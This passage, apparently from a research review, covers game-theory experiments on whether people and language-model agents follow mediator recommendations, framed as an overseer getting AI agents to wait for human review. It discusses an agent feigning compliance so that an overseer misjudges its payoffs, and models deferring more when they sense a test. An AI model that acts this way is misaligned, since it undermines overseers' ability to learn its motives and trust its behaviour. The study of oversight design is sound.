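The low-payoff rule may also have failed because following it requires more trust in the opponent. With these payoffs, acting is worthwhile only if the opponent acts less than 40% of the time. Suppose an opponent obeys any recommendation with probability r and otherwise does the opposite. Under the equal-thirds rule, a player told to act knows that the opponent was told to wait, so acting is worthwhile if r is at least 60%. Under the low-payoff rule, the opponent may also have been told to act, so r must be at least 80%. Participants under that rule obeyed only 54% of the time overall. A player who expected this had good reason to ignore a recommendation to act, even if the low payoff didn't bother them.

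Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, found a way to isolate this kind of doubt. Duffy and Feltovich report their payoffs as follows:

| | Player 2 waits | Player 2 acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 waits** | 39, 39 | 9, 48 |
| **Player 1 acts** | 48, 9 | 3, 3 |

The computer privately told both players to wait with probability 0.25, only the first to act with probability 0.375, and only the second to act with probability 0.375. If everyone obeyed, each player would average 31.125. Participants playing against other people obeyed roughly 80% of the time. They earned well over the mixed-equilibrium payoff of about 21, but less than they would have if everyone had obeyed.

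Cason and Sharma then had people play against programmed partners that always followed their recommendations, and this produced the correlated equilibrium. But a programmed partner removes doubt about what the other player will do and also leaves no other person to help, harm or envy. To separate these effects, Cason and Sharma ran a further treatment in which the programmed partner's earnings went to another participant. The equilibrium still held, so they attribute the earlier disobedience to uncertainty about what the other player would do.

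The payoffs may explain why certainty mattered so much in this game. A player told to wait has a 60% chance of facing an opponent told to act, which is just enough to make waiting worthwhile. If the opponent might disobey, the chance that acting causes a collision falls below 60%, and acting becomes the better choice. The same holds for the overseer's best rule in any version of Chicken where the temptation g exceeds the collision loss ℓ (here 9 and 6). In the review game, where g is 1 and ℓ is 2, doubt about the other agent's obedience gives an agent told to wait more reason to do so. The other agent has probably been told to wait too, so if it disobeys it will act, and waiting avoids a collision.

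In a newer experiment, people were no more likely to follow recommendations when they were certain that the other player would. Aldama, Draganoff and Pahwa (2025), in *An experiment in the role of identity in fostering coordination*, recruited 838 people online to play a two-player game once. Each player got 40 if both waited and 0 if both acted. If only one acted, that player got 50 and the other got 10. Both players were advised to wait with probability 0.3, and each player was advised to act while the other waited with probability 0.35. About three-quarters of participants followed the recommendation, whether they faced a stranger, someone who shared their taste in paintings, someone who did not, or a computer that always complied.

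The two results may be compatible. In this game, obeying is the better choice as long as the other player is more likely than not to comply, so people who already thought the other player would probably comply did not need a guarantee. The instructions also explained when obeying was worthwhile. But doubt about the other player cannot explain why a quarter of people disobeyed, since many did so when they knew the other player would comply.

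Participants were about 20 percentage points more willing to obey "wait" than "act", even though obeying "wait" gained them less. With a compliant partner, obeying "act" gains 10 points, worth 33 cents, while obeying "wait" gains less than one point, worth under 3 cents. An overseer would welcome this tendency, but could not count on it in agents that respond more closely to their payoffs.

### When the other player gets more

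Waiting is harder to accept when it mainly benefits someone else. *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) studied this with 288 people in Istanbul. In the games, both players got nothing unless exactly one of them acted, and the one who acted got more. A computer tossed a fair coin to decide which player to favour. In some rounds the players always received recommendations, and in later rounds a randomly chosen player decided whether both would receive them.

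| Payoffs (acts, waits) | Obeyed "act", imposed | Obeyed "wait", imposed | Obeyed "wait", requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7 | 92% | 84% | 95% |
| 13, 7 | 87% | 79% | 98% |
| 10, 4 | 94% | 67% | 86% |
| 7, 1 | 91% | 58% | 81% |
| 10, 1 | 87% | 47% | 50% |
| 13, 1 | 92% | 41% | 47% |

People nearly always obeyed "act". They obeyed "wait" less often when the gap between the payoffs was larger, or when waiting paid less. Anbarcı and colleagues explain this by *inequity aversion*, a dislike of ending up with less than someone else. It can lead a person to give up a small gain so that both get nothing.

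Doubt that others would obey, rather than inequity aversion, could again explain some of the disobedience. In the 10–1 game, 13% of players ignored an imposed recommendation to act, so someone told to wait would have averaged 0.87 by obeying and 1.30 by acting. But when players in the same game had requested recommendations, 98% obeyed "act". Disobeying "wait" then paid only 0.18 on average, against 0.98 for obeying, yet half of players still disobeyed. Inequity aversion fits this behaviour much better than a calculated gamble does.

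Requested recommendations may have worked better because participants had chosen them, but they also came last, when participants had more experience. The person who requested a recommendation was not significantly more likely to follow it than the person who had not requested it.

### Public advice, private talk and no help

Recommendations might be easier to follow if players knew what the others had been told. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) compared two rules for recommending moves in a game of Chicken. Each player gets 14 if both wait and 2 if both act. If only one acts, that player gets 17 and the other gets 11. One rule always told exactly one player to act, so each could infer the other's recommendation. The other was the equal-thirds rule, which leaves a player told to wait unsure what the other was told.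 If everyone obeyed, both rules would give each player 14 on average.

Over 20 rounds, people obeyed the transparent rule 78% of the time and the equal-thirds rule 72% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they obeyed "wait" significantly more often under the transparent rule (88%) than under the equal-thirds rule (75%). Bone and colleagues point out that if the other player complies, disobeying "wait" lowers a player's expected payoff by 9 under the transparent rule and by only 3 under the equal-thirds rule. The transparent rule never tells both players to wait, so a player who disobeys "wait" is certain to collide with one who complies.

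The 75% figure is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because players in the mixed equilibrium of this game wait 75% of the time anyway. Recommendations to act influenced people more clearly. Under the equal-thirds rule, people followed them 65% of the time, compared with the 25% of the time that players act in the mixed equilibrium.

Some disobedience may serve an overseer's purpose. Anbarcı and colleagues cite an experiment by Bone, Drouvelis and Ray in which people followed recommendations less when the rule left out a cooperative outcome with a higher joint payoff. A player who is told to act but waits, hoping the other player will wait too, is disobeying to reach the outcome the overseer would prefer.

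Without recommendations, the choices of Duffy and Feltovich's participants were broadly independent of their opponents', but people can coordinate when they are able to talk. Duffy and Feltovich describe a 1998 experiment by Moreno and Wooders in which three people each chose heads or tails after sending messages to one or both of the others. Two of them won if all three choices matched, and the third won otherwise. If everyone chose independently at random, the pair would win a quarter of the time, but by secretly agreeing on the same random choice they could win half the time. The pair's choices were highly correlated.

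Such private agreements may do harm when they leave out the person who needs protection. The pair could coordinate this way because their interests were identical, unlike those of the two agents in the review game. These experiments therefore do not show whether, in the same game, direct talk or a mediator would more often lead both agents to wait.

### Whether people can design good rules

A human overseer also has to choose the recommendations. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) had people do this for players that were perfectly rational software. Participants had five attempts at each game and earned money only if the software would follow every recommendation. The best rule was the one that gave the worse-off player the highest possible average payoff.

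In two versions of Chicken, 93% and 96% of participants found some rule that the software would obey, but only 18% and 30% found the best one. Their rules generally recommended mutual cooperation less often than they could have. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37% found the best rule, which is to tell both players to defect. Many kept recommending cooperation too often, though no rational player would follow that recommendation. Human overseers might therefore ask for too little deference in the review game and too much in the advertising game. They could avoid both mistakes by using the linear program if they knew the payoffs.

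People also misjudge how others will receive their advice. Ballyk found that nearly 80% of human advisors sent suboptimal recommendations to people who were wary of their motives. Most of these advisors chose what would have been best for a trusting audience. Prompting them to think about how recipients would likely respond effectively corrected the mistake.

Withholding information may also bring less benefit than the theory predicts. In *For the 'Greater Good'*, Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) designed a recommendation policy to maximize the group's welfare by revealing only part of what was known. In an experiment with 2,600 people, it did no better than telling them everything.

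### How much obedience an overseer needs

Under the best rule for the review game, the probability that both agents wait is 1/2 if they always obey. It falls to r/2 if each follows any recommendation with probability r, independently of the other. In the mixed equilibrium the probability is 4/9, or about 44%, so r must be at least 8/9, or about 89%, for the rule to match it. With the 73% obedience that Duffy and Feltovich observed under the equal-thirds rule, both agents would wait only 37% of the time. With the separate rates for "wait" and "act" that Bone and colleagues found under the same rule, the figure would be about 42%. Both figures are below 44%, so an overseer with agents like these might do better to make no recommendations.

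Obeying must be worthwhile even when others comply only as often as they actually do. An overseer can check this by putting observed compliance rates into the obedience constraint. If the constraint fails, the overseer could share records of past compliance, ask for less, or pay an agent that waits while another acts. The results from Istanbul suggest that such a payment would help people both by raising the payoff from waiting and by narrowing the gap between the players' payoffs.

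The compliance rates are a poor guide to how AI agents would behave. The participants were students and online workers who had a few dollars at stake and sometimes disobeyed out of envy or a wish to cooperate. An AI agent might lack these motives, or might have learned similar ones from human writing. If it calculated its payoffs exactly, it could obey more reliably than people when the constraint holds, but it would also disobey the "mostly wait" rule at once instead of learning to do so over twenty rounds. The participants also never had to let a human stop something they were trying to accomplish.

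An overseer may also have to infer an agent's motives from its actions. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) poses this problem for platforms that advise several strategic agents without knowing their utilities. As in the advertising game, the overseer would have to test the agents together, and long enough for them to learn whether obeying benefits them. Duffy and Feltovich would have overestimated obedience to the "mostly wait" rule if they had stopped after five rounds.

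## Language-model agents offered talk, signals and mediators

Three experiments from 2026 gave language models mediators that could play for them, public reports of what others had chosen, or messages from another agent. None gave an agent a private recommendation, as a computer did for each player in the human experiments, so they test the theory only indirectly.

### Mediators that the models wrote themselves

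*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on a prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which selfish play leaves everybody worse off. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played each game three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points.

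Without help, every model except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected. No recommendation could have changed this for agents that follow their incentives, because universal defection is the only correlated equilibrium in all four games. Similarly, the only correlated equilibrium in the advertising game was for both agents to act.

A mediator instead made choices for the models that delegated to it. Each model proposed a mediator, and the models voted on the proposals. Each model then saw the winning mediator's full plan and decided whether to delegate. Tewolde and colleagues compared this with other arrangements on a scale where 0 is the payoff when every model defects and 1 is the payoff when every model cooperates.

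| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their past play shown | 0.32 | – |
| New partners, with their past partners' play shown too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulated population in which better-scoring models become more common. The models don't learn during the simulation, so the column shows which models would spread, not how further training would change them.

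With a mediator, Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged about 0.86, while GPT-4o averaged 0.24. In some of its reasoning, GPT-4o identified the best action but then randomized to "stay unpredictable". The obedience constraint would not predict how such an agent behaves, because the agent disobeys even when it has correctly worked out that it should obey.

The models were also fairly good at designing mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and in a trust game, delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the mediators they proposed. But the models were designing for themselves, and cooperation raised their payoffs. If an overseer's mediator favoured review over points, the models would have less reason to vote for it or delegate to it.

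A side result was that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the stag in a stag hunt without a mediator, although both players do best if both choose it. Agents may therefore need help even when they have no conflict to resolve, which is relevant to the cyber crisis.

### Public reports and messages between agents

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) had groups of two, three or five copies of the same model play the stag hunt. The seven models tested included GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Agents chose in turn, and each saw a public transcript of earlier choices with a one-sentence justification for each. An agent that chose the stag got 4 if enough agents chose it and 0 otherwise, while an agent that made the safe choice always got 2.

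The experimenters secretly designated some agents as corrupted. Whenever one of these agents chose, the simulator reversed its choice, both in the transcript and in the calculation of payoffs, and the same model wrote a justification for the reversed choice. In groups of five that needed three stag choices, the results were:

| Corrupted agents | Original choices would have succeeded | Reversed choices succeeded |
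|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse therefore comes directly from the simulator reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose the stag and the simulator reverses four of those choices, only one stag choice remains.

The agents did respond to the transcript. In this five-player game, an agent should choose the stag if it expects each of the others to do so with probability above about 39%. Liu and colleagues calculated the threshold for each setting and compared it with the share of stag choices in the transcript. Predicting that an agent would choose the stag when the share exceeded the threshold matched 83% of 2,852 decisions, though only about 62% of Llama's. A public recommendation in the cyber crisis would rely on the same kind of response.

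However, the prompt had told the agents to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium, so they were not only pursuing their own points. The transcript misreported what corrupted agents had chosen but correctly showed which choices would count, so agents that believed it were not making a mistake. The experiment therefore cannot show whether agents would be misled by a false report about what others will *do*, which an overseer would need to know if someone tampered with its announcements.

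Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) play ten rounds of one of four games. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each agent sent one non-binding sentence before every round, and both saw the messages before choosing. Talk cut the average rate at which agents changed their action between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9%. Of 96 combinations of model, game and story, 71 became significantly more stable and five became less stable.

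One of the games, Snowdrift, has the same payoff order as Chicken. Each agent gets 3 if both wait and 0 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. The temptation is therefore 2 and the collision loss is 1, so in a single round both agents should wait at most 11% of the time with talk and at most 20% with private recommendations. But talk raised the share of rounds in which both waited by at least 26 percentage points in every game, so in Snowdrift that share must have exceeded both limits.

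This does not refute the theory, because agents that meet repeatedly can punish each other later. But Qwen and Granite did not seem to respond to incentives at all when they could not talk. In the game Harmony, one action is better whatever the partner does, yet in 591 of 600 pairings both Qwen agents kept switching away from it and back. The messages made these agents more consistent and raised their payoffs, but an overseer could not have predicted their behaviour from an obedience constraint.

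### A model of play that is close to obedience

Since agents rarely satisfy every obedience constraint exactly, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, relax the constraints. For each player i and action aᵢ they introduce a *slack* γᵢ(aᵢ), which is zero or positive, and require

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ γᵢ(aᵢ)

for every alternative action bᵢ. The left side is the player's expected gain from switching whenever aᵢ comes up, multiplied by how often it comes up. With zero slack, this is the ordinary obedience constraint.

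Usually, many distributions satisfy these conditions. The equilibrium is the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the conditions allow. It always exists and is unique for given slacks. If the slacks are large enough, it is uniform.

In the review game, a slack of 0.1 on each agent's "wait" would raise the maximum rate at which both agents wait from 0.50 to 0.55. An agent told to wait would then give up about 0.13 on average by obeying. But the equilibrium is a prediction of how the agents will play, not a rule that an overseer would choose. With zero slack, it predicts that both agents wait only 26% of the time, exactly one acts 59% of the time and both act 15% of the time.

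Zhao and colleagues fit their model by searching for the slacks whose equilibrium comes closest to the observed frequencies of joint actions. They compare their model with the logit model, a standard description of imperfect play in which players choose independently and favour actions with higher expected payoffs. Their data include 201,600 single-round decisions by six deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5.x models in twelve two-player games that people had played in an earlier experiment. The table shows the average mismatch between each model and the data, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit.

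| Who played | Cases | With slacks | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Two AI models | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| A person and an AI model | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The new model fits human play much better than the logit model does, and AI play slightly better. Both models fit AI play far worse than human play. The logit model fits the mixed cases better, but no person played with an AI model in these. Zhao and colleagues built them by combining the separate choice frequencies of people and AI models as if they were independent, which is what the logit model assumes.

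Flexibility probably explains some of the new model's advantage. In a two-action game it has four adjustable slacks, while the fitted logit model has one parameter, and the comparison uses the same data for fitting and scoring. The new model also did better in 111 of 147 comparisons on larger games and in all 56 with three players, but it has even more slacks in those games.

More importantly for an overseer, nobody sent these agents recommendations. The slacks were fitted as if someone had recommended every action an agent took. A large slack on "wait" would mean that agents often waited when acting would have given them a higher payoff, but not that they would wait because an overseer asked. To measure that, an overseer would have to send recommendations, record what each agent did, and find out how large a gain agents will give up to obey.

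### Learning what the agents want

An overseer that knows neither the agents' payoffs nor their slacks could try to learn the payoffs by offering small rewards. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) develops such a method. The mediator knows the available actions and its own goal, but sees only what the agents do. It sends no recommendations while learning.

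Suppose the overseer of the review game wants to know how tempted agent 1 is to act when agent 2 waits. It would proceed as follows:

1. Pay agent 2 so much for waiting that it nearly always waits. The method uses twice the full range of payoffs, which is 14 points here.
2. Offer agent 1 a fixed payment for waiting, and count how often both agents wait over many rounds.
3. If both wait at least three-quarters of the time, conclude that the payment covers the temptation, apart from a small margin of error. If they do so at most a quarter of the time, conclude that it does not. Anything in between means that the payment is close to the temptation.
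4. Test two payments in this way, a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the range that might contain the temptation. At least one gives a clear answer. Discard the part of the range it excludes, and repeat.

Repeating this for every agent and every combination of actions reveals how much better or worse each action is than the others, but not the payoffs themselves, because adding the same amount to all of an agent's options would not change its behaviour.

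The method assumes that agents learn from experience. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always taking the single best action, and over N rounds it must not exceed C√N for some constant C. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that the overseer can then learn every payoff to within ε, apart from those irrelevant constants, in a number of rounds proportional to at most

M n³ C² / ε²

where M is the number of joint actions, n is the number of agents, and payoffs run from 0 to 1. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many rounds.

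Even for the review game, with C equal to 1, their formula requires 9,216 rounds for each of the first two payments. Dividing the payoffs by 7 puts them on the required scale, and an ε of 0.01 then guarantees each difference between payoffs to within 0.14 points. With only that guarantee, the temptation could still be as high as 1.14 and the collision loss as low as 1.86. A rule safe in that worst case would have both agents waiting 44.9% of the time, barely more than the 44.4% in the mixed equilibrium. The final tests would take millions of rounds. These are worst-case figures, and real agents might reveal their preferences in far fewer rounds.

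Long tasks are harder because the error in the gain from disobeying can reach 2ε times the number of situations in which the agent might have to choose. The bound on the number of rounds also grows with the inverse square of how often the rarest situation arises, and an overseer may care most about rare situations. A situation that arises 1% of the time could take 10,000 times as many rounds as one that always arises.

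Once it has learned enough, the mediator computes its best rule and sends recommendations, with payments to encourage the agents to follow them. Yorulmaz and Başar show that over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, the agents' average departure from the recommendations shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), and the average payment in proportion to T^(−1/8). Halving the average payment would take about 256 times as many rounds.

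Learning can also require the behaviour the overseer wants to avoid. To measure the collision loss, the overseer would have to pay agent 2 to act and then pay agent 1 to act as well, which would corrupt the database thousands of times. It would presumably do this in a simulation, where the agents might behave differently.

It is also unclear whether language models satisfy the regret condition. In Harmony, an agent that alternated in step with its partner gave up 3 points every other round, and its regret would keep growing at that rate if it kept alternating.

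An agent that planned ahead could cause a different problem by pretending to be more compliant than it is. If agent 1 accepted payments of just over 0.5 for waiting, the overseer would conclude that its temptation was 0.5 instead of 1. With probability 4/7, the best rule would then tell both agents to wait. With probability 2/7 it would tell only agent 1 to act, and with probability 1/7 only agent 2. If agent 2 obeyed, agent 1 would average 5.71 by obeying and 6 by always acting, compared with 5.25 under the original rule. The regret condition rules out this pretence if the agent keeps it up long enough, because an agent that accepts too little loses points in every learning round, but an agent that expects to recover those losses later might accept them.

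### How these games differ from human review

Waiting in these experiments never meant submitting an action to a person who could block it. An agent that cooperated lost some points at most, and never had to let someone stop a task it was trying to finish.

The points had no value except what the prompt gave them. Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximize their own score, while Liu and colleagues told models to help the group. These instructions may explain some of the difference in cooperation. A deployed agent has aims from its training as well as its prompt, and an overseer may not know how it weighs them.

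Developers also train language models to follow instructions, so a model might obey "wait" because it reads the recommendation as a command. That would help the overseer, but it would not show whether the obedience constraint held. A model's obedience to a rule that satisfies the constraint is therefore poor evidence for the theory unless the same model disobeys a rule that violates it.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. A payoff matrix looks like a textbook exercise, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is so common in training data. Lorè and colleagues left the usual names of their games out of the prompts, but a model could still identify a game from its payoffs. Recognition could skew results in either direction, because a model might repeat the equilibrium from its training data, or it might defer more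 than it would in real work because it infers that someone is checking.

### An experiment that would test the theory

The review game offers a direct test, because the theory predicts that the same recommendation will work in private and fail in public. The overseer would tell both agents to wait 40% of the time and each agent to act alone 30% of the time, rather than use the overseer's best rule, which is unsuitable because it leaves an agent told to wait indifferent between waiting and acting. The experimenters would explain the chosen rule and the payoffs to each agent, use neutral labels for the actions, and start every play with a fresh context so that agents could not retaliate later.

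In the first stage, each model would play against a program that always obeys, as in the experiment by Cason and Sharma. The theory then makes a definite prediction for each case:

| What the model sees | Gain from obeying "wait" |
|---|---|
| Private recommendation to wait | +0.29 |
| Public recommendation that both wait | −1 |
| Public recommendation that only the other player act | +2 |
| Private recommendation to wait, under a rule that tells both to wait 80% of the time | −0.67 |

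A model that responds to incentives would obey in the first and third cases and disobey in the others. One that treats recommendations as commands would obey in all four. One that recognizes the game as Chicken and always plays the same move would ignore the recommendations. Asking each model for the probability that the other player will wait would help to separate miscalculation from disobedience. After a private recommendation to wait under the first rule, the correct answer is 4/7.

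In the second stage, two models would play each other. If they obeyed the private recommendations, both would wait 40% of the time. In the public version, suppose they obeyed every announcement that told exactly one of them to act. After an announcement that both should wait, both could wait at most 4/9 of the time in equilibrium, so overall both would wait no more than 18% of the time.

The experiment need not be large. About 400 pairs in each version would usually be enough to detect a difference if models obeyed "wait" 75% of the time in private and 65% in public when the rule assigned "wait" to both. This calculation assumes that decisions are independent. Models are sensitive to wording, so the experimenters should also vary the prompts and payoffs instead of repeating one prompt.

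A third stage would replace the points with a coding task. Two agents would each prepare a change to a shared database, and an agent that waited would send its change to a human reviewer, who might reject it. Half of the agents would learn that their recommendation came from a random device and half that it came from their overseer, but the probability of each recommendation would be the same for both groups. Any difference in obedience would show how much agents follow recommendations because of the sender rather than the payoffs.
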